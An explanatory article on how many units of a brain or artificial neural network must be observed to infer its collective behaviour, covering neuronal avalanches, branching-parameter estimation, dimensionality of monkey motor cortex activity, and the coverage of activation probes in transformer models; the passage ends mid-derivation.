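# How many of a network's internal units must be observed to reconstruct its behaviour

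## What it means to observe part of a network

A neural network, in a brain or in a computer, is a large collection of simple units that pass signals to one another. The units are neurons in a brain, and in an artificial network they are numbers that the computer recalculates for every input. Subsampling means observing only some of these units and inferring something about the whole. Neuroscientists usually have to subsample, because the circuits they study hold many millions of neurons and most experiments record hundreds or thousands. People who monitor AI models could often observe more of the network, but they mostly read a small part. In both fields, how many units are enough depends heavily on what the observer wants to know.

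### The formal problem

In *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022) consider a system of M units. A probability distribution P describes the units' joint activity over time, including how often each pattern occurs and which units tend to fire together. The observer sees only N of the units, with N much smaller than M, and these have their own joint distribution, Q. The aim is to find a mapping from Q back to P. This is usually too hard, so in practice the observer picks a summary of the activity, such as its average level, and looks for a mapping from the summary of the observed units to the summary of the whole system.

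When an observer records only some of a network's units, the hidden ones keep affecting the recorded ones. Two neurons may fire in step because a third, unrecorded neuron drives them both, and an analyst can easily infer a connection between the two that does not exist. Sampling in time is a different and more familiar problem. The observer sees every unit, but only at certain moments, and signal processing has standard tools for filling the gaps.

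Recording for longer does not necessarily make up for missing units. Levina and colleagues illustrate why with a series of random numbers in which neighbouring values are similar. Means taken over short stretches of the series vary widely around the true mean but are correct on average. Variances taken over the same stretches are too small on average, because neighbouring values stay close to their local mean. Too little data therefore makes the estimated mean noisy and the estimated variance biased. Missing units can also bias an estimate, and recording for longer reduces the noise but not that bias.

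How the observer picks the N units also matters. In random sampling, every unit is equally likely to be picked. In window sampling, the observer sees every unit in one region and none outside it, as when a microscope images a single patch of cortex. A window gives full local detail, but the region may differ from the rest of the network.

Levina and colleagues use the sandpile model to show the difference. The model is a grid of cells in which an overloaded cell topples onto its neighbours and can set off a cascade. When they observed randomly chosen cells, the distribution of cascade sizes kept roughly its true shape. When they observed a compact square, the distribution had peaks at the size of the square and at multiples of it, which are absent for the full grid. These peaks appear because cascades in this model are compact, so one that reaches a small window tends to fill it.

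Even random sampling can give biased results. Suppose a researcher picks half the people in a town at random and counts the friendships among them. The people are representative, but the sample leaves out about half of each person's friends, so everybody looks less connected than they are. The bias depends on the system, the sampling scheme and the quantity being measured, and nobody has a general theory for removing it.

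### Five reconstruction targets

The quantity of interest is the reconstruction target, and it comes in five broad kinds.

- A population statistic is a number or curve that describes the network as a whole. The average firing rate of all the neurons in a brain region is one.
- The geometry of activity is the layout of activity patterns: which lie close together and which far apart. An observer might ask whether a monkey's response to a picture of a dog is nearer to its response to a wolf than to its response to a teapot.
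- A label is a category that the observer wants to assign to an input or a behaviour. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, trained small classifiers to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the internal numbers of GPT-2, an early language model. Each classifier saw 768 of those numbers. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, it scored the toxic one higher about 82 to 85 per cent of the time.
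- The full input-output map is what the network would do on every possible input. For a chatbot that means its reply to any prompt that anyone might type.
- The last target is whether the computation was changed. A customer who pays for a large model may want to check that the provider did not quietly run a smaller one.

The number of units that must be observed depends on the target and the acceptable error. In the simplest case, the target is an average, such as the mean firing rate of a region with a million neurons whose rates have a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second. The typical error from a random sample of N neurons is the standard deviation divided by the square root of N. A sample of 100 neurons therefore gives the average to within about 0.5 spikes per second, and reducing the error to 0.05 requires 10,000 neurons. These figures would be almost the same for a region with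 a billion neurons.

Those same 100 neurons are close to useless for working out how the region is wired or how it would respond to a stimulus that the experiment never presented.

When each active unit in a network activates m others on average at the next step, observing a single unit can be enough to estimate m. Levina and colleagues describe an estimator that does this in many networks by using the time that correlations take to decay. Random subsampling distorts the strength of the correlations but doesn't change their decay time. The more obvious method, regressing the activity at each step on the activity just before, gives badly wrong estimates when only part of the network is observed.

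Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, argue that the number of neurons that must be recorded to recover the geometry of activity depends on the complexity of the task and the tolerated error, not on the size of the circuit. A small recording could therefore be enough even for a large circuit. The argument relies on conditions about how activity spreads across neurons, which a given network may not meet.

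### Dimensions and the participation ratio

The activity of different units often rises and falls together. If a thousand neurons are active in unison, an observer who has recorded one learns little from the rest. The number of units can therefore greatly overstate how complex the network's activity is, so researchers also want to count the independent directions in which that activity varies.

The standard tool starts from the covariance matrix, a table that records how strongly each pair of units varies together across inputs. Its eigenvalues give the amount of variance along each of the main directions of the activity. Listed from largest to smallest, they form the covariance spectrum. The participation ratio turns the spectrum into a single number:

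participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

Suppose the covariance matrix of three units has eigenvalues 7, 7 and 1. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares, or 15²/(49 + 49 + 1) = 225/99, which is about 2.27. This reflects two strong directions and a weak third. The ratio would be 3 if the same total variance were spread equally over all three directions, and 1 if it all lay along one. Counting nonzero eigenvalues gives 3 for the original eigenvalues, and would still give 3 if the last one were a millionth, which is why people prefer the participation ratio.

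The participation ratio is itself a victim of subsampling. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that under fairly mild assumptions the naive estimate follows a rule like the one for electrical resistors in parallel:

1/(estimate) ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of observed units) + 1/(true value)

Suppose the true value is 100 and an experimenter records 100 neurons over 1,000 stimuli. The right-hand side is 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.021, so the estimate is about 48, less than half the true value. With 1,000 neurons it would be about 83. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the calculation that pair a unit or an input with itself, and correct it by leaving those terms out. The rule assumes that the observer drew both units and inputs at random, so it can't be relied on when the observer sees only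 the units within a window.

### The units of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a numbered position. Each position has a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out representing the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. Both parts add their results to the vector rather than replacing it.

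This running vector is called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all the layers share. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

An activation is the number that one unit takes on a given input. The relevant units are coordinates of the residual stream and feed-forward units. A feed-forward unit is one of the intermediate numbers inside a layer's feed-forward part, and it is the closer analogue of a neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that the computation inside the feed-forward part acts on each unit separately, so a single unit may mean something on its own. The residual stream has no built-in axes. A concept may lie along any direction in it, spread over thousands of coordinates, so there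 is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to stand for anything.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Its builder must choose a layer and a token position. The final position of the prompt is a common choice because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole text. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the label, but not that the model uses that information, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method.

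Activation monitoring runs such probes on a deployed model. It is a form of window sampling, because the probe reads every coordinate of the residual stream at one place in the model and nothing from elsewhere.

How small is the window? *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the dimensions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and the later Llama-3.3-70B keeps them: 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, and 28,672 feed-forward units in each layer. (The 70 billion are the fixed weights on the connections, not units.)

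| What the observer reads | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer, one position | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Residual stream after every layer, one position | 80 × 8,192 | 655,360 |
| All feed-forward units, one position | 80 × 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| All feed-forward units, 1,000-token text | 1,000 × 2,293,760 | about 2.3 billion |

A probe at one layer and one position reads 8,192 numbers, while the model computes about 2.3 billion feed-forward activations over a 1,000-token text. That ratio is less than four in a million, which seems as poor as the coverage of brain recordings in neuroscience.

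However, this comparison overstates the difficulty. A recorded neuron is one cell among many, whereas the residual stream at a given layer is the sum of everything earlier layers have written at that position, including information that attention moved from other positions. Later layers get their input only from this stream, so someone who has the weights and reads the stream at one layer, for all positions, can compute every later activation exactly, up to rounding. The fraction of units observed is therefore a poor guide to the fraction of information observed, and it can be especially poor in a transformer.

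### Who can see what

Most of a brain's activity and wiring is hidden from researchers. Electrodes take up space and disturb the tissue around them. Gao and Ganguli noted in 2015 that the number of neurons experimenters could record at the finest resolution had been doubling about every 7.4 years. At that pace, they expected it to take more than a century to reach the million to billion neurons in a typical mammalian circuit for complex behaviour.

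Researchers with full access to an artificial network have none of these problems. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* explains that they can record every unit without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and return later to find the same units unchanged. They also know the exact strength of every connection, whereas neuroscientists often lack even a map of which connections exist. If they fail to record an activation, they can run the same input again.

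Even with access to every unit, researchers observe a network on only a sample of its possible inputs. When Chun and colleagues measured the participation ratio in a Llama 3 model, they had all 4,096 coordinates of its last layer, so, as expected, correcting for unobserved units made almost no difference. But they had only 483 sentences in each language, and when they used a tenth of those, the uncorrected estimate was much too low. Gao and Ganguli also pointed out that researchers knew every connection and activation in the deep networks of the time and still could not explain how the networks worked.

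Storage is one reason an owner who can see everything might read only a part. Text takes about 2 bytes per token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the activations at a single place in a single layer take about 8,000 bytes per token, roughly 4,000 times as much, according to *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained tools for breaking activations into interpretable features. That project regenerated activations as needed instead of saving them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a similar project at Google, did save them, and needed about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model over 8 billion tokens. All sites and layers of that model and a smaller one took about 17 pebibytes. The project still found storage cheaper than running the model again, so an owner can recompute everything, but doing so is expensive. For the successor project, Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing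 about 110 petabytes.

A live monitor needs less storage because it can discard activations as soon as it has used them, but it has to keep up with the model. Khatri measured the delay on GPT-2 running on a laptop processor. Eight small neural-network probes, placed directly in the path of generation, added only 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7 per cent of the model's normal running time. On the faster chips that serve commercial models, the same work would take up a larger share of each step, but Khatri had not yet measured how much. The delay grows with the number of layers and positions that the probes cover, so reading everything would slow the generation of every token further.

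Outsiders face a stricter limit because they see only what the provider agrees to release. A customer, auditor or researcher who uses a model through its provider's interface normally gets text and no activations. They may not know how many layers the model has, how wide those layers are, or the value of M. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) addresses the problem of recovering such architectural facts from outside.

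## Neuronal avalanches recorded with sixty electrodes

Activity in the cortex often comes in bursts. A few neurons fire and set off others, and the cascade spreads until it dies out. Neuroscientists call this a neuronal avalanche. To find avalanches, they divide a recording into bins a few milliseconds long and look for runs of consecutive bins that contain activity, with an empty bin at either end. The size of an avalanche is the number of events in the run, and its duration is the number of bins.

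In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded avalanches in cultured rat cortex with a grid of 60 electrodes. The probability of an avalanche of size s fell roughly as s^(−3/2), so an avalanche ten times as large was about 32 times less likely. This is a power law, which means the avalanches had no typical size. *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) reproduces the curves for 15, 30 and 60 electrodes. All three follow the same slope until they cut off at an avalanche size about equal to the number of electrodes.

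Researchers took this curve as evidence about how activity spreads through the whole network. *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (Beggs, 2022) explains the reasoning in terms of m, the average number of neurons that one active neuron activates at the next step. Activity fades if m is below 1 (a subcritical network) and grows if m is above 1 (a supercritical network). When m is exactly 1, the network is at a critical point, where theory predicts power-law avalanches, with an exponent of 3/2 in the simplest model. Theory also predicts that networks transmit the most information near this point, because signals die out too soon in a subcritical network and are lost in a supercritical one, where too many neurons fire. The criticality hypothesis is the idea that brains operate near the critical point.

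The argument extrapolates from a few dozen electrodes to a network of many thousands of neurons, so whether it holds depends on how leaving neurons out of the recording affects the curve.

### Avalanches in pieces

An avalanche can leave the recorded sites, travel through unrecorded tissue and come back a few steps later, so the recording shows two small avalanches with a silence between them. Priesemann, Munk and Wibral (2009), in *Subsampling effects in neuronal avalanche distributions recorded in vivo*, measured this distortion in three simulated systems that were built to be critical. Each ran on a grid of 2,500 cells, of which they observed at most 16. None of the three showed a power law under this sampling, and the estimated m was below 1, so an observer would have called all three subcritical.

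They then compared the simulations with recordings from up to 16 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex of three macaques. The monkeys' avalanches did not follow a power law either. They most closely matched avalanches in the sandpile model, a critical system, when the model was observed at a similar arrangement of sites. The lack of a power law in a sparse recording is therefore poor evidence against criticality.

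In the 2009 simulations, window sampling added false peaks to the sandpile's size distribution only when the observed sites were close together, and it added none in the other two models. Levina and colleagues point out that the slope of the rest of the curve is also wrong, so removing the peaks doesn't correct the distribution.

Windows can still help distinguish critical networks from others. Levina and colleagues describe a method called box scaling, which measures how far apart two units must be before their activity stops being correlated, and repeats the measurement in smaller and smaller windows. This distance shrinks in proportion to the window's width in a critical network, but changes much more slowly in other networks once the window is wide enough. In human brain scans, the distance shrank in proportion to the window's width.

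### Recovering the full distribution

Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, worked out what random sampling does to the size distribution and how to reverse it. Suppose an observer records N of M neurons at random, so that each spike has a probability p = N/M of being seen. An avalanche appears with size s if its true size is s + k and the observer misses k of its spikes:

P_sub(s) = Σₖ P(s + k) · C(s + k, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ᵏ

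Here P is the true distribution, P_sub is the observed one, and C(s + k, s) is the number of ways to choose which s spikes the observer sees.

For large avalanches there is a simple approximation. If the observer sees a tenth of the neurons, an avalanche of 10,000 spikes appears as one of about 1,000, give or take 30. Avalanches of observed size x are therefore mostly those of true size x/p. Sampling also squeezes the whole range of sizes by a factor of p, which raises the probability at each size by 1/p. The result is

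P_sub(x) ≈ (1/p) · P(x/p)

If the true distribution is a power law, P(x) = c·x^(−γ), this becomes c·p^(γ−1)·x^(−γ). The slope stays the same, and the height varies with the number of observed neurons, N, as N^(γ−1).

The next step is to find a rescaling that puts the curves for every N on top of one another. Its general form is

P(x, N) = N^(−α) · f(x·N^(−β))

where f is a single curve that does not depend on N. For a power law, f(y) is proportional to y^(−γ), so the right-hand side varies with N as N^(βγ−α). This has to equal N^(γ−1), which gives the condition α − βγ = 1 − γ. Many pairs of α and β satisfy it, but most of them require the observer to know γ already. With α = β = 1, both sides are 1 − γ whatever γ is.

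The largest avalanches lead to the same choice of α and β. In a finite network, the power law breaks off above the largest typical avalanche size. This cutoff appears in the recording at p times its true size, so it is proportional to N. The cutoffs line up only if β = 1, and the condition then requires α = 1.

Curves for different N are said to collapse if they coincide once every size is divided by N and every probability is multiplied by N. An experimenter who can't record more neurons can still test for collapse by comparing the curve from a 60-site recording with the curves from random subsets of 30 and 15 of those sites.

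The avalanche-size distributions never collapse fully at very small sizes, because a randomly sampled power law is a power law only at large sizes. The deviations get larger as p falls. Levina and Priesemann call them "hairs" because they grow on the head of the distribution.

In subcritical networks, avalanches die out at a size that does not depend on the size of the network, and beyond that size the distribution falls exponentially, as e^(−λs). If a fraction p of the units is sampled at random, an exponential remains exponential, but its rate becomes ln((e^λ + p − 1)/p). This is close to λ/p, the value required for the simple rescaling to work, only if λ is much smaller than p. For a pure exponential with λ = 0.001, the curves collapse almost perfectly when more than 1 per cent of the units are sampled, but not below that. No single rescaling can align both the power-law part of a subcritical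 distribution and its exponential tail, so the curves fail to collapse, which helps to tell subcritical networks from critical ones.

All of this assumes that each avalanche in the network appears as one avalanche in the recording. If the recording splits an avalanche into fragments, wider time bins can rejoin them, but bins that are too wide merge separate avalanches. When Levina and Priesemann observed 128 of 16,384 units in a simulated critical network, short bins gave too steep a curve. With bins of 32 time steps or more, the curve had the right slope and no longer changed with bin width. A safe bin width exists only if the pauses between avalanches are much longer than the avalanches.

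### The culture experiment

Levina and Priesemann applied the test to published recordings of cortical neurons taken from rat embryos and grown in dishes for up to five weeks. Each culture held about 50,000 neurons. The eight-by-eight grid of electrodes had 58 usable sites, or about one for every 860 neurons, and each site could pick up several nearby neurons.

The curves from smaller and smaller subsets of sites did not collapse early in development, for example on day 6, but they did by day 21. The distribution changed very little for bins between 0.25 and 8 milliseconds, which suggests that the pauses between avalanches were long enough to separate them. Levina and Priesemann conclude that the cultures organised themselves towards a critical state as they matured. They extrapolate that avalanche sizes in a full mature culture would follow the power law over six orders of magnitude, compared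 with three in the recording.

The collapse covers only subsets of the 58 sites. Extrapolating from 58 sites to 50,000 neurons relies on the theory, which assumes random sampling. The electrodes sit 0.2 millimetres apart on a regular grid, which is neither a random sample nor a tight window. Levina and Priesemann recommend that future arrays scatter their electrodes irregularly over the whole network. Some mature cultures also had a small surplus of very large avalanches, about 2 in every 10,000, which the theory does not predict.

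### Estimating m from a few neurons

The branching parameter m can be estimated indirectly from the size distribution, or from how activity changes over time. Let A_t be the number of active neurons at step t. In a branching process, the expected number at the next step is m·A_t + h, where h is input from outside the network. An observer who sees every neuron can plot each step's activity against the previous step's and fit a straight line, whose slope is m.

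When few neurons are recorded, the line is much too flat. The observed count at each step depends partly on which neurons happened to fire. That chance part carries no information about the next step, so the observed counts look less related from step to step than the totals are. Wilting and Priesemann (2016), in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, simulated a network with m = 0.9, in which activity lingers. Recording 10 per cent of the neurons gave an estimate of 0.312 for m, and recording 1 per cent gave 0.047, which is close to the value for neurons that fire independently.

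Their solution is to fit many lines. The multistep regression estimator compares the activity at step t with the activity k steps later, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Write a_t for the observed activity, which on average is p·A_t. The chance errors at different steps are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance between steps:

Cov(a_t, a_{t+k}) = p² · Cov(A_t, A_{t+k}) = p² · mᵏ · Var(A)

The slope at lag k is this covariance divided by the variance of the observed activity:

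r_k = b · mᵏ, where b = p² · Var(A) / Var(a)

The chance errors add to Var(a), so b is below 1 unless the observer observes every unit. But b is the same at every lag, so subsampling lowers the whole curve without changing its rate of decay. The observer can therefore estimate m from the decay without knowing b, p or the size of the network.

Suppose m = 0.98 and the observer has so few neurons that b = 0.2.

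| Lag k | Slope with every neuron observed (0.98ᵏ) | Slope with b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.027 |

The one-step method would give m = 0.196. Dividing the slope at lag 2 by the slope at lag 1 gives the correct value, 0.98, and any other pair of lags leads to the same result. If b were 0.02, every number in the last column would be ten times smaller, but the ratios would not change. The correlation time, −Δt/ln(m), would also stay the same, at about 198 milliseconds for 4-millisecond steps. Real slopes are noisy, so the estimator fits the curve b·mᵏ to many lags at once. A small b makes the slopes harder to measure, which is why the method needs a long recording.

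Wilting and Priesemann checked the multistep method on measles records from Germany, where doctors report nearly all cases. For measles, m is the average number of people one patient infects. The one-step and multistep estimates of m agreed on the full records. When the researchers deleted cases at random, the one-step estimate fell but the multistep estimate did not change.

They then analysed recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, cat visual cortex and rat hippocampus. The estimates of m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.984. For the cat, the one-step method gave 0.271 using all 50 recorded neurons and a median of 0.057 using one neuron at a time. The multistep method gave 0.984 and 0.954 respectively.

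The small difference between 0.984 and 1 matters because one extra spike in a branching process leads on average to 1/(1 − m) spikes in all, counting itself. That is about 60 when m is 0.984, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1. Wilting and Priesemann conclude that these living brains were close to the critical point but below it. The mature cultures looked critical, but a culture in a dish is cut off from the senses and the rest of the brain, so it may be in a different state.

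### Which exponents survive

Avalanches have exponents other than the one for size, and missing units affect some of them less than others. In *Inferring global exponents in subsampled neural systems*, Conte and de Candia (2025) simulated a critical branching process on about 16.8 million units and observed as few as one unit in 1,024. Two of their measures are based only on activity over time, not on avalanches. The power spectrum gives the strength of slow and fast fluctuations. Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far activity strays from its local trend over increasingly long periods.

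| Exponent | All units observed | Some units observed |
|---|---|---|
| Avalanche size | 1.5 | 1.5 over a shrinking range of sizes; lost at 1 in 1,024 |
| Avalanche duration | 2 | 2 not found at any duration |
| Growth of average size with duration | 2 | About 1.3 at 1 in 256 |
| Power spectrum | 2 | 2 over a range of frequencies |
| Detrended fluctuation analysis | 1.5 | 1.5 over a range of time spans |

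The last two survive for the same reason the multistep estimator works. The fragments of a broken avalanche remain correlated in time because they belong to one cascade. Counting avalanches treats the fragments as separate events, whereas the power spectrum uses the whole signal. For this model, Conte and de Candia show that the observed spectrum is the true one multiplied by (N/M)², plus a constant. The constant masks the fast fluctuations but leaves the spectrum's shape intact at low frequencies. With one unit in 1,024 observed, the usable range of frequencies was narrow, but it widened when they simulated a larger network.

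In a fully observed critical system of this kind, the power-spectrum exponent equals the exponent that describes how avalanche size grows with duration. When subsampling distorts the second exponent, an experimenter can infer its true value from the first. Conte and de Candia confirmed the pattern on a two-dimensional lattice where units activate only their neighbours. With every site observed, the two exponents were 1.70 and 1.69. As they observed fewer sites, the spectral exponent stayed close to 1.7 and the size exponent fell.

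Neither model has inhibitory neurons or long-range connections, and Conte and de Candia have not yet tested the method on recordings. But the distortion seems to matter for real data. Carvalho, Fontenele and colleagues attribute scaling relations measured in brains to the subsampling of a standard critical model (*Subsampled Directed-Percolation Models Explain Scaling Relations Experimentally Observed in the Brain*, 2021).

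### Do power laws show criticality?

Even a perfect reconstruction of the avalanche statistics might not settle whether a brain is critical. Erdi and Ribeiro (2026), in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, describe the criticality hypothesis as influential but still debated, and ask what evidence would be definitive.

Since other processes also produce power laws, researchers added a stricter test. In a critical system, the exponents for size, duration and the growth of size with duration should satisfy

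(duration exponent − 1) / (size exponent − 1) = growth exponent

Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, applied this test to two systems that are not critical: a standard model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons simulated away from its critical point, and a set of random spikes whose average rate drifted over time. All 32,000 simulated distributions passed the check for a power law, and many choices of cutoff also satisfied the equation. An earlier study had used the same procedure to classify cultures, slices and brains from several species as critical, without trying it on a non-critical system.

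Beggs accepts that random processes can imitate many signatures of criticality. He replies that experiments on living networks find interactions between neurons, information processing and correlations over long times, all of which the imitations lack. This is a reasonable answer to the random spikes, but a weaker one to Sipling and colleagues, whose alternative has interacting neurons and long-range correlations.

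They point out that the equation follows from the absence of a typical scale, whether or not the system is critical. They argue that firing uses up resources such as chemical energy, which recover slowly, so their level acts as a memory of past activity. In simulations, this produced power laws over a wide range of recovery times, not just at a single critical value. To test their explanation, they propose using a drug to slow a culture's energy supply. The power law should persist if they are right, but soon disappear if the culture is at a critical point.

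The electrodes can also create power laws. *A unified picture of neuronal avalanches*, by Neto, Spitzner and Priesemann, simulated electrodes that average over many nearby neurons. When the electrodes were close together, they picked up overlapping groups of neurons, and their signals could show power laws even in a non-critical network. Recordings of individual spikes distinguished critical from non-critical networks. Neto and colleagues find that both kinds of published data are consistent with a slightly subcritical brain, which agrees with the multistep estimates.

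The multistep estimator avoids part of this dispute because it measures how far m is from 1 and does not test for a power law. But it assumes that activity spreads roughly like a branching process. Wilting and Priesemann tested this assumption and discarded the recordings that did not fit.

### The conditions

Subsampling scaling and the multistep estimator both rely on random or nearly random sampling. Subsampling scaling needs every spike to have the same chance of being observed, and the estimator needs the observed activity to rise and fall, on average, in proportion to the total. Recording only the neurons within a window can violate both requirements. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality* that narrow fields of view have made the cortex look more subcritical than it is.

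For materials that break in bursts, however, *Subsampling of avalanches in the fiber bundle models of fracture* (2025) favours a connected patch over scattered points. A large patch tends to capture a local burst whole or miss it entirely, so fewer bursts are recorded as fragments.

The multistep estimator also needs stationarity, meaning that the statistics of the activity stay the same throughout the recording. If a stimulus raises the input for a while, all the neurons become more active together. This slow change looks like activity persisting in the network, so the estimate of m is usually too high. One warning sign is slopes that level off above zero instead of decaying, and Wilting and Priesemann rejected recordings that showed it. For experiments with repeated trials, *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) describes a variant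 that computes the slopes within each trial and then averages them, which works better when mean activity differs a lot between trials.

Finally, the units must share the property being measured, so one neuron is enough to estimate m only if the activity it takes part in is typical of the whole network. Stefens and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and found several overlapping subnetworks at different distances from the critical point. The avalanches linked to arousal spread widely and were the closest to the critical point. A cortex organised like this has no single m, and an estimate from a few neurons may describe only the subnetworks they belong to.

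## Monkey motor cortex and the number of neurons needed to recover the geometry of activity

The branching parameter and the avalanche exponents each describe a whole network with a single number. The geometry of activity is more detailed because it includes the distance between every pair of activity patterns. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) developed a theory of when a small recording can recover this geometry, and tested it on recordings from monkeys reaching for targets.

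Each monkey moved its hand from a central point to one of eight targets around it, while electrodes recorded neurons in its motor and premotor cortex. One monkey made about 146 reaches to each target and the other about 220. Averaging over the repeats gives each neuron's typical firing rate at every moment of a reach. The rates of M recorded neurons at one moment define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. As the reach unfolds, the point traces a curve, and the curves for all directions together form a curved surface. (Here M is the number of recorded neurons and N the number in the whole network, the reverse of Levina and Priesemann's notation.)

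Such surfaces usually occupy few dimensions. Gao and colleagues reviewed 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, with between 20 and about 1,000 recorded neurons. In all of them, 12 dimensions or fewer accounted for a large share of the variance. This could mean that the circuits are simple, that the tasks are simple, or that the experimenters recorded too few neurons to detect more dimensions.

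### Neural task complexity

Gao and colleagues separate these explanations using neural task complexity (NTC). If a reach lasts for a time T and the activity pattern takes a correlation time τ to change appreciably, the curve can turn in a new direction only about T/τ times, however many neurons the circuit has. Similarly, reach directions span 2π radians, and activity changes appreciably only when the direction changes by more than some correlation angle Δ.

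For a task with K parameters, such as time and direction, the definition is

NTC = C · (L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K) / (λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ_K)

Each L is the range of one parameter, and each λ is the distance over which activity stays similar along it. The top of the fraction is therefore the volume of the task, and the bottom is the volume of a patch within which activity hardly changes. The constant C depends on how similarity fades with distance. In the monkeys it followed a bell curve, so each parameter contributes a factor of √(2/π), about 0.8, to C.

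The theorem is that the dimensionality D, measured by the participation ratio, obeys

D ≤ min(M, NTC)

The limit M is obvious, since M neurons cannot span more than M dimensions. To prove the other limit, Gao and colleagues use a table that gives the similarity between the activity patterns at every pair of moments in the task. Apart from a scale factor, this table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix of the neurons, so it has the same participation ratio. That ratio is also equal to

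(sum of the diagonal entries)² ÷ (sum of the squares of all entries)

Any similarity between two different moments adds to the denominator and lowers the dimensionality. Activity that repeats itself, for example, revisits the same patterns instead of moving in new directions. Gao and colleagues simplify the table in steps, removing long-range similarities and replacing uneven ones with their averages. Each step can only raise the ratio. The final table depends only on the ranges of the task parameters and the smoothness of the activity. Its dimensionality is the NTC, so the dimensionality of the real activity cannot exceed the NTC.

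### The reaching data

With two parameters, C is 2/π, and the range of directions is 2π. The formula becomes NTC = 4T/(τΔ). An average reach lasted 600 milliseconds, so for the first monkey

NTC = (4 × 600) / (126 × 1.82) ≈ 10.5

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons (M) | 109 | 42 |
| Correlation time (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation angle (Δ) | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
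| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality (D) | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that D was close to the NTC, so the simplicity of the task and the smoothness of the activity explain the low dimensionality. The argument is stronger for monkey H, whose D was about two-thirds of the NTC, than for monkey G, whose D was just over half. If D had been close to M and far below the NTC, the experimenters would probably have needed to record more neurons. If it had been far below both, something in the circuit would have been restricting the activity.

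The theory predicts that recording more neurons would not help much. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, the dimensionality would stay below 10.5 and 8.6 even in a recording of all roughly 500 million neurons in a macaque's motor cortex.

Gao and colleagues analysed 100 to 600 millisecond stretches of single reaches, and also the ring of activity patterns for all eight directions at a single moment. In both cases, dimensionality rose with the data's NTC. They could not record every neuron, but they could test the effect of having fewer. Dimensionality hardly changed when they randomly discarded a third or two-thirds of monkey H's neurons, leaving 72 or 36, or half of monkey G's, leaving 21.

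This is roughly what Chun and colleagues' rule for the bias of the participation ratio implies. If the true dimensionality is 4 and there are many inputs, the estimate is about 3.9 from 109 neurons and 3.6 from 36. In a task with a true dimensionality of 40, the same loss of neurons would lower the estimate far more, from about 29 to 19.

The dimensionality of activity can be lower than the limit set by the NTC. Gao and colleagues simulated a network of 400 neurons in which signals passed down a chain and grew at each step. Activity changed quickly, so the NTC was 102, but the dimensionality was only 40 because the patterns near the end of the chain dominated. A low NTC is still a plausible explanation for many laboratory results. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, also describes low dimensionality as likely in constrained tasks, but notes that large recordings from mice have challenged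 the idea that it holds generally.

### Recording as a random projection

Even an accurate count of dimensions does not determine the shape of the surface, because two surfaces can both occupy seven dimensions and have quite different distances between their points. Gao and colleagues therefore ask how many neurons are needed to recover these distances accurately.

They compare recording to casting a shadow. Suppose a circuit has three neurons and an experimenter records two. The circuit's activity traces a curve in three dimensions, and the recording is that curve's shadow on a flat wall. If the curve runs at an angle to all three axes, its shadow looks much the same whichever two neurons the experimenter records.

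To measure a random projection of the neural activity, an experimenter would need M random weighted sums of the activity of all N neurons, which no electrode provides. But if the surface on which the activity lies is randomly oriented relative to the neuron axes, recording M randomly chosen neurons distorts it in the same way as taking M random sums, so the existing mathematics of random projections applies to ordinary recordings.

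For any pair of activity patterns, the error is

√(N/M) · (distance over the recorded neurons) / (distance over all neurons) − 1

The square root corrects for the shorter distances that come from adding up fewer neurons. The distortion, ε, is the largest such error over all pairs of patterns on the surface. Because ε depends on which neurons the experimenter records, Gao and colleagues use the value it stays below for 95 per cent of random choices of neurons.

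Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, explain where the required number of measurements comes from. For a single pair of patterns and a small ε, the probability that M random projections give an error larger than ε is at most

2 · e^(−Mε²/4)

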